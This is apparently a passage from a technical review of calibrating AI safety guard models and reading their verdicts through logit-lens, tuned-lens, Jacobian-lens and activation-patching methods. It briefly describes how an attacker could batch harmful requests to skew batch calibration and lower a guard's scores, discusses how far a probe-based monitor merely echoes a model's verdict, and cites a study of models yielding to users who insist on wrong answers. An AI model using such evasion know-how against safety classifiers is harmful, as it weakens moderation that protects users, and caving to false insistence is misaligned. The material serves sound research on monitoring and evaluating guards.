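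Contextual calibration lowered the average prompt ECE for every guard except WildGuard, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts. But two of the seven prompt sets contain only unsafe messages, so adding a positive number to every D brings the scores closer to the labels on those sets, whether or not it helps elsewhere. Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 7.6% to 4.1% and from 8.8% to 4.5% on these two sets, but rose from 13.9% to 28.3% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 69% of the messages are safe. On the five sets other than the all-unsafe ones, calibration raised its average ECE slightly, from 19.2% to 19.9%. WildGuard's ECE after calibration was at most 0.2% on the all-unsafe sets and 58.7% on OpenAI's.

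Aegis Defensive shows the same effect in reverse. It flagged the blank input, so the correction lowers every D. Its ECE rose on both all-unsafe sets and fell from 30.2% to 15.6% on OpenAI's set. After the correction, its ECE was within 2.3 percentage points of the uncorrected ECE of Aegis Permissive on every prompt set, which suggests that the two guards differ mainly by a constant shift in D.

For replies, contextual calibration made seven of the nine guards worse. Liu and colleagues think a blank input gives a poor estimate of the bias when the guard classifies a prompt and a reply together.

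Batch calibration worked only on fairly balanced data. Three of the four reply sets are between 45% and 55% unsafe, and on those MD-Judge's ECE fell by about one percentage point or less. On the fourth, which is 17% unsafe, ECE rose from 7.7% to 22.9%.

### Why the share of unsafe messages matters

Bayes' rule explains this result. A calibrated guard's D is the sum of two terms:

D = log [p(message | unsafe) / p(message | safe)] + log (share of unsafe messages / share of safe messages)

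The first term measures how strongly the message itself points to a violation, and the second depends only on how common violations are. If the guard is calibrated, its average unsafe probability equals the share of unsafe messages, so batch calibration subtracts exactly the second term. The resulting probabilities would be correct if half of all messages were unsafe.

Most applications probably see far fewer. If 5% of messages are unsafe, the second term is log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, and batch calibration adds 2.94 to every D. A message with a D of −2, which has a 12% chance of being unsafe, ends up with a D of 0.94 and a stated probability of 72%. The guard would flag it, although seven out of eight such messages are harmless. An attacker could also send many harmful requests at once, which would raise the batch's average unsafe probability and lower D for every message in it.

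The same formula can adapt Platt scaling to a new share of unsafe messages. If an operator fits a and b on a balanced benchmark and then deploys the guard where 5% of messages are unsafe, subtracting 2.94 from the corrected D accounts for the change. This works only if the safe and unsafe messages in deployment resemble those in the benchmark.

### New data and new policies

A temperature works better when the labelled examples resemble the messages in use. Liu and colleagues fitted T again on 100 examples from the training part of WildGuardMix, a set of prompts and replies, and evaluated it on the test part:

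| Guard and task | Uncorrected | T from XSTest | T from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, replies | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

The ECE for prompts remained high even with matching data. This may be because Liu and colleagues didn't consider temperatures above 5. The best temperature was above 5 for five of the six general-purpose models that Hu tested.

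Hu used half of the pooled test items to fit T and the other half to measure ECE, so the two halves matched closely. For five of the models, ECE fell from between 12% and 20% to between 3% and 6%. Llama 3.1's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, still more than twice as high as the others. It flags most harmless items, and temperature scaling can't correct errors that are mostly in one direction.

Changing the instructions can also make a correction obsolete. When Hu reworded the moderation instruction, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama 3.1 flagged fell from 97% to 49%. Swapping the letters that stood for the two answers had an even larger effect on OLMo 2, another general model, raising the share of acceptable actions it flagged in a set of moral judgments from 3% to 73%. A guard trained on a fixed template would probably change less, but a new policy can still move its D.

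After a policy change, temperature scaling and Platt scaling need examples labeled under the new policy. Contextual calibration needs only another forward pass with the blank input, and batch calibration adjusts automatically with the next batch. But because these last two methods don't use labels, they can't detect when the guard misapplies the new policy.

### Corrections on newer guards

Temperature scaling has had some success on newer guards. Pinneri and Louizos found that it lowered ECE for several, including versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a single temperature reduced the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. That guard has no label tokens, but it also computes its score by subtracting a safe score from a harmful score and applying a sigmoid, so temperature scaling works the same way.

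In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on less familiar data. They trained a 600-million-parameter guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several forms, such as a prompt, a conversation and a record of an AI agent's actions. They evaluated it on three outside benchmarks, one with long agent records and two with policies supplied in the input. The guard uses a separate two-class output instead of label tokens.

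| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 30.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 18.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 15.3% |
| Thermometer | 10.2% |
| Calibration during training | 7.9% |

Thermometer trains a small additional model to predict a suitable temperature. Pham and colleagues' own method, in the last row, adds a term to the guard's training loss. For each version of a case, the term compares the guard's confidence with the average probability that the guard gives the correct label on the other versions. It penalises confidence above that average more heavily than confidence below it, because a reviewer can catch an uncertain verdict but may never see a confident mistake. Unlike the corrections above, this method changes the guard's weights, so it can also change how the guard ranks messages.

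The comparison isn't fully controlled. Temperature scaling can't change a verdict at the usual cut-off, yet on one benchmark the guard's F1 was 66.8 without correction and 64.7 with temperature scaling. The two results therefore probably come from different training runs or cut-offs, which may also explain part of the difference in ECE.

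## Applying the logit lens to the safe and unsafe labels

The logit lens gives a view of how the network arrived at a verdict, whereas rescaling or shifting D only changes how an operator acts on it. The lens treats the residual vector after an intermediate layer as if it were the final one and converts it to logits with the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix. Using only the two label rows of that matrix gives a value of D after every layer.

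The logit lens dates from 2020. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it worked well on GPT-2, where the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer, but badly on several later models.

No published study appears to have applied the logit lens to a dedicated guard model such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. The closest work is by Zhang and colleagues, who computed the label logits of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard from the final output but examined the earlier layers with fitted probes, which don't use the label rows. The evidence on how the lens behaves therefore comes from other models, and guard models may behave differently.

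### Computing D after each layer

The final residual vector is the vector after layer l plus everything that later layers add:

h(L) = h(l) + outputs of layers l+1 to L

The logit lens leaves out the later outputs. For a guard, the procedure is:

1. Fill in the guard's template and find the verdict position, as for the ordinary D.
2. Run one forward pass and store the residual vector at that position after every layer.
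3. Apply the model's final normalisation to each stored vector.
4. Multiply the result by the difference between the two label rows.

D(l) = [row(unsafe) − row(safe)] · norm(h(l))

The same formula works for any two words. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash and "filed a". The lens logit was 20.37 higher for "bug" than for "insect".

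After the last layer, D(l) must equal the guard's ordinary D, apart from rounding, which provides a check on the code. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, ran this check on every prompt in a study of why a chat model uses a word despite an instruction to avoid it. A common reason for failing the check is normalising the last vector twice. Hugging Face's code for Llama models, for example, returns the last vector with the final normalisation already applied, but the earlier ones without it.

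### Vector length and capped logits

The learned weights in RMS normalisation are the same for every message, so one can fold them into the label direction. Let r be the difference between the two label rows with each entry multiplied by its learned weight, and let rms be the root mean square of a vector's entries. Then:

D(l) = r · h(l) / rms(h(l))

The root mean square is positive, so D(l) always has the same sign as r · h(l). The length of h(l) affects only how large D is for a given value of r · h(l). If a layer adds something perpendicular to r, the top of the fraction stays the same and the bottom usually grows, so D can move towards zero even if the layer added no evidence for the other label. Doubling h(l) leaves D unchanged, because the top and bottom both double.

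ShieldGemma needs one more step. Google built it on Gemma 2, which passes each final logit z through a soft cap:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(z / 30)

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so capped logits stay between −30 and 30. A higher raw logit always gives a higher capped one, so the cap can't change the sign of D, but it can shrink D when the logits are large. For example, raw logits of 20 and 18 become 17.5 and 16.1, which reduces D from 2 to about 1.4. With raw logits of 2 and 0, D stays very close to 2.

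A lens for ShieldGemma should therefore compute both label logits and cap them before subtracting. The capped D is no longer a single dot product, so it is harder to split into parts. He et al. left two newer Gemma models out of one comparison because this kind of cap makes their scores nonlinear.

### An invented example with four layers

Suppose a guard with four layers judges a harmful request. All the numbers below are invented.

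| After | r · h | Root mean square | D | Pairwise probability | Label mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.00001 |
| Layer 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.0001 |
| Layer 2 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.310 | 0.002 |
| Layer 3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.35 |
| Layer 4 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.999 |

The final verdict is "unsafe", with a D of 4. Under the logit lens, D is positive after layer 1, negative after layer 2, and positive again after layer 3.

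The first row is the same for every message because it depends only on the last token of the template, perhaps a newline. Its D of 0.4 therefore contains no information about the message, although it looks like a slight preference for "unsafe".

### When has the verdict formed?

One answer is the settling layer, the first layer where the lens favours the final verdict and continues to favour it at every later layer. In the example, this is layer 3. Layer 1 doesn't count, because the sign changes after layer 2.

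In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Yuan-Chao Hu (2026) used a similar measure on ordinary text. Hu applied the logit lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters and found that tokens settled late in most of them. That measure compares a token with the whole vocabulary, so a verdict can settle earlier under the two-label definition, but never later. If "unsafe" is the most likely of all tokens from some layer onwards, it is also ahead of "safe" in those layers, but it can be ahead of "safe" long before it overtakes every other token.

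The settling layer does not depend on the size of D. If a borderline message has D values of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1 in the last three layers, its verdict settles only at the last layer, even though D has barely changed. Reporting the final D alongside the settling layer makes such cases easy to spot.

Another option is to choose a probability threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 for the final label, the verdict in the example forms at layer 4, and with 0.8 it forms at layer 3. The result also depends on the scale of the guard's logits, since doubling every D would move many messages over the threshold at an earlier layer without changing any verdict. Nobody has calibrated the lens at intermediate layers, so a lens probability of 0.9 at layer 3 doesn't mean that nine in ten such messages end up with that verdict.

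A threshold rule should also require the probability to stay above the threshold. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability until layer 22. When the model followed the instruction, the word's probability rose to a peak around layer 25 and then fell. If the peak had been above the threshold, a rule based only on the first crossing would have recorded the forbidden word as the model's answer.

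A third measure is the AUC of D(l) at each layer, computed over a whole dataset. By the layer where AUC stops rising, the lens can distinguish the classes about as well as it ever will. AUC isn't defined for a single message, but unlike the other two measures, it isn't affected by a constant preference for one label.

The labels for this calculation can come from human annotators or from the guard's own final verdicts. With human labels, AUC at the last layer equals the guard's ordinary AUC, which is below 1 because the guard makes mistakes. With the guard's own verdicts, AUC at the last layer is exactly 1, because every message with the verdict "unsafe" has a higher final D than every message with the verdict "safe". The guard's verdicts are better for finding the layer where the verdict forms, and human labels are better for finding the layer where the lens can detect actual harm.

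### Splitting D among the parts of the network

The lens shows D after each layer, but it doesn't show which parts of the network produced the final value. Direct logit attribution does this by splitting the final D into contributions. Since the final vector is a sum, r can be multiplied with each term separately:

contribution of a block = r · (block's output) / rms(h(L))

Here a block is the attention part or the feed-forward part of a layer. An attention block consists of heads, each of which brings in information from earlier positions in its own way. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the same formula gives each head's contribution. The contributions of the starting vector, the attention heads and the feed-forward blocks add up to D.

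For the invented guard, suppose the feed-forward block in layer 4 adds 8.0 to r · h. Dividing by the final root mean square of 3.0 gives a contribution of 2.67. The full split might look like this:

| | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2 | −0.13 | −0.47 |
| Layer 3 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Layer 4 | 0.33 | 2.67 |

The starting vector contributes the remaining 0.07, for a total of 4.0.

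These contributions differ from the steps in the lens curve. D rises by 2.5 between layers 3 and 4, from 1.5 to 4.0, but layer 4 contributes 3.0. The final vector is longer than the one after layer 3, so its divisor is larger, and everything before layer 4 contributes only 1.0 to the final sum instead of 1.5.

Rana used the same formula for the forbidden words, but with one word's row instead of the difference between two rows. On questions with a strong pull towards the word, the last layer's feed-forward block added 12.4 to the word's logit when the model used the word anyway and 9.7 when the model avoided it. That layer's attention lowered the logit by 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

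Part of the 12.4 may be a shift added equally to every word in the vocabulary, which wouldn't affect the output. With a guard, subtracting one label's row from the other removes any shift that the two labels share. For ShieldGemma, the contributions add up to the value of D before the cap is applied.

Finding out which earlier heads supplied the information that a block needed takes an intervention such as activation patching.

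### When neither label is a likely token

The lens produces logits for the whole vocabulary at every layer, and in early layers the labels may rank far below the most likely tokens. After layer 1 of the invented guard, the label mass is 0.0001, so other tokens hold 99.99% of the probability. D is 0.6 at this layer, but it only compares two very unlikely tokens.

The leading token at such a layer may be unrelated to the answer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two of the models Belrose and colleagues examined, the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half of the layers. At a guard's verdict position, the input token might be a newline or the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

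A lens plot for a guard should show the label mass and the rank of each label alongside D. Ranks of 1 and 2 mean that the lens output already looks like a choice between the labels. D could have the same value with ranks of 40,000 and 41,000, but calling it a verdict would then be wrong.

Low label mass is a warning sign at the last layer but normal at an early one, where D may still rank messages correctly. The AUC at that layer would show whether it does.

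### Lens bias and the blank-input curve

The logit lens can also favour certain tokens regardless of the input. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging both the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities over a large sample of text, then comparing the two averages. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave the tokens the model predicts 16 to 32 times too little probability, on a geometric average. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model differed from those of the 12-billion-parameter version by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

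A bias towards "safe" also distorts the settling layer. A lens that gives a negative D in every early layer, whatever the message, will make "safe" verdicts appear to settle at the first layer and "unsafe" verdicts much later, even if the network processes both kinds of message at the same pace.

A blank-input curve helps to reveal this. One runs the guard on its usual template with an empty message, computes D after each layer, and plots the result next to the curve for the real message. Here is the invented request again, with invented values for a blank:

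| After | D, request | D, blank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lookup | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Layer 2 | −0.8 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Layer 3 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 2.4 |
| Layer 4 | 4.0 | −3.0 | 7.0 |

After layer 1, the request's D is positive but slightly lower than the blank's, so it isn't evidence of a verdict. After layer 2, the request's D is negative, which alone would suggest "safe", but it is 1.0 higher than the blank's, so the harmful content has already moved D towards "unsafe".

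The blank curve has the same weakness as contextual calibration. A blank message is safe, so in late layers the curve includes a correct verdict as well as any bias. A second baseline, such as the average D over equal numbers of safe and unsafe messages, avoids this problem but needs labelled data.

### A low AUC from a classifier that had the answer

The model may still contain the information when the lens separates the labels poorly. Rai and Ganguly (2026) give an example from particle physics in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, by whether they started with a top quark or with a lighter quark or gluon.

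The network had four layers that processed individual particles, followed by two class blocks that gathered information for the verdict. Rai and Ganguly applied the logit lens after each stage. In each of the first four layers, they applied it to the average of the particle vectors. They also fitted a new linear probe at each stage.

| After | Lens AUC | Fitted probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Particle embedding | 0.575 | 0.918 |
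| Particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| Particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| Class block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Class block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The first class block raises the logit lens's AUC from 0.111 to 0.973, but a linear probe can already separate the jets almost as well after the first particle layer. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the class block mostly changes the direction in which the network stores the information, so that it matches the direction the final classifier uses.

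The AUC of 0.111 means that the lens ranked most of the jets backwards. Swapped labels can cause a lens AUC well below 0.5 in a guard, so it makes sense to check for them first. If the final D is correct, the intermediate vectors probably store the distinction between safe and unsafe in a direction that partly opposes r.

The early layers also affected the output. When Rai and Ganguly removed attention heads one at a time, the model's logit difference fell most after removing two heads in the first and second particle layers, where the lens AUC was 0.366 and 0.541.

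This may be an extreme case, because the final classifier was trained on the output of the class blocks and had never received an average of particle vectors. In a guard, the stored vectors all come from the position whose final vector goes to the unembedding matrix, so the mismatch is probably smaller. But in the general-purpose models that Lombardo and colleagues studied, predictions also took the right form only in the last fifth of the layers. Comparing the lens with a fitted probe at each layer would show how large the gap is for a particular guard.

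### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to correct both the bias and the change of direction. For each layer, they train a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l) that translate the residual vector into the form that the final layer would produce. Applied to the two labels, it gives:

tuned D(l) = [row(unsafe) − row(safe)] · norm(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

The vector b(l) represents the average output of the later layers. The logit lens replaces that output with zero, which is a poor guess if the later layers tend to add roughly the same thing to every input. The matrix A(l) corrects for information that the network stores in different directions at different depths. If A(l) leaves every vector unchanged and b(l) is zero, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

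Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's:

loss = average over text of the sum of p_final(item) × log [p_final(item) / p_lens(item)]

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction, so a tuned lens for a guard would learn to predict the guard's verdict, including its mistakes, rather than the label an annotator would choose. Belrose and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that it predicted the final output better than the logit lens and with much less bias.

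Fitting a tuned lens takes a lot of data. Belrose and colleagues trained each one on about 65 million tokens. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, A(l) alone has almost 17 million entries per layer. A guard gives only one verdict per message, so a lens fitted to the verdicts on a few thousand messages could easily memorise them.

A lens trained on a guard's base model may also work on the guard. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it, with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. On a set of conversations, it did about as well as a lens trained for Vicuna. But Vicuna still writes ordinary text, and training a guard to output one of two labels may change the late layers more than Vicuna's training did.

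The tuned lens can also show a verdict before the network has computed it. Suppose a guard flags nearly every message about bombs. If an early layer represents the topic, the lens can learn that this topic usually leads to "unsafe" and give a large positive D at that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes this tendency to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require unspoken intermediate steps.

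A curve of label logits can also contain much more than the verdict. In experiments with images and one-word answers, Fedzechkina and colleagues used a tuned lens to trace the logits for "Yes" and "No" through the layers. From these traces, they recovered much of what the residual stream contained about the image, including objects the question hadn't mentioned. Two guard messages with the same verdict might therefore have different curves just because they are about different things.

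### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations* introduced, corrects for changes of direction without training the lens to match predictions. It asks how a small change to the vector at layer l would affect the final vector. A Jacobian is the table of all these slopes, with one entry for each pair of input and output dimensions. The method computes it at many positions in 1,000 prompts of ordinary text and takes the average:

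J(l) = average of ∂h(L, position t′) / ∂h(l, position t), for t′ at or after t

Applied to the labels, the lens is:

Jacobian D(l) = [row(unsafe) − row(safe)] · norm(J(l) h(l))

The tuned lens estimates which label the vector predicts, while the Jacobian lens estimates which label the vector would push the model towards. If a topic correlates with unsafe verdicts but doesn't affect the output, it should have little influence on the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens's averaging over prompts is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt.

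In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens agreed closely with the logit lens in the last several layers and produced interpretable words at earlier layers where the logit lens didn't. The Jacobian lens's output was mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term b(l) to correct for the average output of later layers, so a blank-input curve is still necessary.

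Two features of the method are not well suited to guards. First, the slopes include effects on all later positions, whereas D concerns only the next token. A version limited to the current position gave similar results overall in the paper. Second, the slopes come from ordinary text, but a guard always uses the same template, where a vector's effect on the output may be quite different from the average.

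In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) compared the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on four open models. They asked questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After a model had answered correctly, several scripted participants insisted on a wrong capital. Ni and Zou then looked for the original country in the residual stream of models that had given in.

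They counted a hit when the country was among the lens's top 100 tokens, and subtracted the hit rate for an unrelated control. In three of the models, the difference was 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24 with the Jacobian lens, but at most 0.06 with the logit lens. In the fourth, Llama 3.1, it was 0.03 with the Jacobian lens. Without the top-100 requirement, the logit lens also ranked the country above the control, and in one model it did so slightly more than the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens's advantage therefore depended partly on the cut-off. For a guard, D could likewise favour the right label at a layer where neither label is in the top 100.

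Both corrected lenses also depend on the text used to fit them. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses for Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text. At one layer, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, while two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts.

A guard's lens could vary in the same way, depending on whether it is fitted on web pages or on filled-in moderation templates. Web pages rarely call for a one-word safety verdict, while a tuned lens fitted on the templates may learn little more than how to guess the label. Anyone who reports a settling layer from a fitted lens should refit the lens on different text and check that the layer stays the same.

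## Causal tests of the layer at which a verdict forms

A lens or probe can read a verdict from a layer even if the model never uses the information it reads. For example, a probe at layer 10 might predict the verdict from the topic of a message, while the guard bases its verdict on the verb in the request, and information about that verb reaches the verdict position only at layer 20. Erasing the topic from layer 10 would then ruin the probe's accuracy without changing any verdict.

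In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) separate three claims about a layer: that its vectors predict the verdict, that changing those vectors changes the verdict, and that the model relied on them to reach its verdict. Lenses and probes test only the first claim. Activation patching tests the second by replacing a vector with the one from another input. The third is harder to establish, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim to have done so.

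### Swapping a vector between two runs

Patching needs two inputs that differ in one small way and get opposite verdicts. They should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The procedure is:

1. Run both inputs and store the residual vector at every position after every layer.
2. Run the unsafe input again, but at one layer and one position, replace its vector with the stored vector from the safe run.
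3. Let the remaining layers run normally and read the label logits.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

A simple check on the code is to replace a vector with itself. Rana confirmed that this reproduced the original probability exactly.

Recovery measures how far a patch moves the output towards the other input's verdict. With P for the pairwise probability of "safe", which equals sigmoid(−D):

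recovery = (P in patched run − P in unsafe run) / (P in safe run − P in unsafe run)

Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the patched run gives the same probability as the safe run. A value above 1 means the patch overshot, and a negative value means it moved the probability away from the safe run's.

In an invented example with a four-layer guard, the unsafe message has a D of 4, so P is 0.018, and the matching safe message has a D of −3, so P is 0.953.

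| Patch after | P, changed word patched | Recovery | P, final token patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.930 | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.00 |
| Layer 2 | 0.700 | 0.73 | 0.050 | 0.03 |
| Layer 3 | 0.100 | 0.09 | 0.600 | 0.62 |
| Layer 4 | 0.018 | 0.00 | 0.953 | 1.00 |

After layer 3, for instance, patching the final token gives (0.600 − 0.018) / (0.953 − 0.018), or 0.62.

The values at both ends of the table are almost guaranteed. Patching the changed word very early is nearly the same as editing the message. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives this explanation for why patching early layers flipped many verdicts of a model that was judging solutions. After the last layer, the changed word's vector is no longer used, so patching it has no effect. Patching the final token has no effect at the start, because it is the same token in both inputs and its vector starts out identical.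 After the last layer, patching it has the full effect, because its vector alone determines the logits.

Patching can reveal the depth at which one site stops working and the other starts. Patching the final token at an early layer fails because later layers still attend to the original word and rebuild the original verdict. Once the patch works, the final position already holds most of the information that determines the verdict, and the remaining layers don't undo the patch's effect. The handoff layer is the first layer at which patching the final input token recovers, on average, over half of the other input's verdict, which is layer 3 in the example.

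### Recovery in probability and recovery in D

Recovery can be computed from D instead of P, and the results can differ considerably. In the table, patching the changed word after layer 3 gives a recovery of 0.09 in P. The corresponding D is 2.2, which is 26% of the way from 4 to −3. The sigmoid compresses most of this change, so the switch between the two sites looks more abrupt in probabilities than in logits.

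The handoff layer can also change when recovery is computed from probability instead of D. If D is 8 in the unsafe run and −1 in the safe run, a patch that moves D halfway, to 3.5, has a recovery of 0.5 in D but only 0.04 in probability. If D is 1 in the unsafe run and −8 in the safe run, a halfway move has a recovery of 0.96 in probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that patching results are sensitive to such choices and recommends the logit difference. *Beyond Scores* (2026), which patches the final position of language models that rate summaries, uses the logit difference in the same recovery formula.

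### Matched pairs of images and questions

The most detailed test of this kind on safety verdicts used models that accept images as well as text. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) built pairs of image-question combinations. Each image and each question is harmless alone, but one combination in each pair is dangerous. In 57 text pairs, the image stays the same and one word or number in the question changes. For example, a photo of a railing at the edge of a drop appears with either "Can I stand behind the railing?" or "Can I stand beyond the railing?" In 60 image pairs, the question stays the same and part of the image changes. For example, someone asks whether to cross, and the traffic light differs between the two images. Two annotators had to agree on every label.

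The models were Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, all general-purpose models instructed to classify the combination. "Yes" meant safe and "No" meant unsafe, the reverse of ShieldGemma's labels, so D here is the "No" logit minus the "Yes" logit. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed recovery from the pairwise probability of "Yes".

They patched only pairs in which a model classified both inputs correctly. For text pairs, the two inputs also had to differ at exactly one token position, which excluded words that the tokenizer split differently. Qwen classified both inputs correctly in 43 of the 57 text pairs, and 36 of those met the token requirement.

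The image pairs were harder. InternVL3 got both sides right in only 15 of 60, the average for independent coin flips. Its scores weren't necessarily random, because a model biased towards "Yes" can give the dangerous picture a clearly higher D than the safe one and still classify both as safe. The patching tests leave out such pairs.

For each text pair, the team patched every position from the changed word to the end, one at a time, at every layer. They patched in both directions and at four strengths, from a quarter of the way towards the other run's vector to full replacement. In Qwen, which has 64 layers, a pair with 20 such positions requires 10,240 forward passes. For image pairs, they patched the group of image tokens covering the edited region, the most important word in the question, or the final input token.

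### The handoff to the final token

In all three models, patching the changed word gave a recovery near 1 in early layers, which then fell to about zero. Patching the final input token gave almost no recovery in early layers, but recovery rose sharply in the layers where the changed word was losing its effect. Patching the positions in between had much smaller effects on average.

The table gives the handoff layers, counting from zero, for safe vectors inserted into unsafe runs at full strength.

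| Model | Pairs | Eligible pairs | Handoff layer | Recovery one layer earlier | Recovery at handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | text | 36 | 45 of 64 | 0.426 | 0.694 |
| | image | 25 | 44 of 64 | 0.086 | 0.513 |
| InternVL3-8B | text | 32 | 19 of 28 | 0.350 | 0.617 |
| | image | 15 | 18 of 28 | 0.068 | 0.526 |
| Gemma-3-12B | text | 26 | 26 of 48 | 0.496 | 0.813 |
| | image | 25 | 26 of 48 | 0.394 | 0.903 |

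The handoff comes after roughly 70% of the layers in Qwen and InternVL3 but 56% in Gemma. The exact layer is less certain than the general region. Gemma's recovery on text pairs was 0.496 at layer 25, so a single pair could have moved its handoff one layer earlier. Inserting unsafe vectors into safe runs instead gave layers 45, 19 and 25 for text pairs and 45, 20 and 25 for image pairs.

These values are also averages over pairs. A mean recovery of 0.5 could come from every verdict moving halfway, or from half of the verdicts switching completely while the others don't change. The handoff layer therefore describes a model on a set of pairs, and the handoff for an individual message may occur earlier or later.

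The image results mostly followed the same pattern. Patching the edited region worked in early layers, but recovery was usually below 1. The image editor had altered pixels outside the marked region in 46 of the 60 pairs, and the part of the model that processes images can spread information beyond the region. The region's effect also dropped to nearly zero before the final token's effect became strong. In the layers between, the information was presumably spread over positions that the team didn't patch, such as other words of the question. Patching the question's most important word had comparatively little effect.

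### A direction taken from other pairs

Replacing a whole vector transfers everything that differs between two runs. For the questions "Can I plug my computer in here?" and "Can I plug my finger in here?", this includes the difference between computers and fingers as well as any difference in the verdict. To find out how much of the effect is specific to a pair, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues averaged the difference over all the other eligible pairs:

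direction = average over other pairs of (final-token vector in safe run − final-token vector in unsafe run)

They computed the direction separately for each layer, then added it to the final token's vector in an unsafe run or subtracted it in a safe run. For text pairs, this had nearly the same effect as ordinary patching at every layer. For image pairs, the direction started to work in about the same late layers but sometimes overshot, particularly in InternVL3, where the results also varied more between pairs.

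The direction contains nothing from the pair it changes, so the final token's vector must have a component that affects the verdict and is common to many pairs. This is expected in the last few layers, because the rows for "Yes" and "No" in the unembedding matrix are the same for every input, so a vector that favours "Yes" in one run tends to favour it in another. The more informative result is that the shared direction starts to affect the verdict at about the handoff layer. The team compared the direction with random ones as a predictor of the verdict but doesn't report adding random directions to the runs, which would have shown how easily any large change moves the verdict at those layers.

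### When the verdict becomes readable

The same average difference can serve as a linear probe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues left out one pair, computed the direction from the rest, and scored the two held-out inputs by how far their final-token vectors extended along that direction. They first rescaled each entry of the vectors so that a few highly variable entries wouldn't dominate the score. They included every pair, even those the model had misclassified.

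They then measured the AUC of these scores against the model's verdicts and against the dataset's labels. AUC for the model's verdicts was between 0.43 and 0.68 over the first third of the layers and between 0.94 and 1.00 at the handoff layer.

| Model | Pairs | First layer with AUC above 0.9 | Handoff layer | AUC for dataset label, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | image | 40 | 44 | 0.82 |
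| | text | 42 | 45 | 0.94 |
| InternVL3-8B | image | 18 | 18 | 0.75 |
| | text | 18 | 19 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-12B | image | 20 | 26 | 0.78 |
| | text | 21 | 26 | 0.84 |

The direction comes from the dataset's labels, but it predicts the model's verdicts better than it predicts those labels. When the model's verdict is wrong, the score tends to be wrong in the same way. A monitor built on this direction would mostly provide the verdict a few layers early, without independently checking whether it is right. The experiment doesn't rule out a correct judgment elsewhere in the model.

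Random directions at the handoff layer had a typical AUC of 0.61 to 0.63 on image pairs, even with the better sign chosen for each. The best few did well, with a 97.5th percentile of 0.87 in Qwen. In later layers, the best random directions came close to the fitted one, probably because the verdict by then accounts for much of the variation in the final token's vector.

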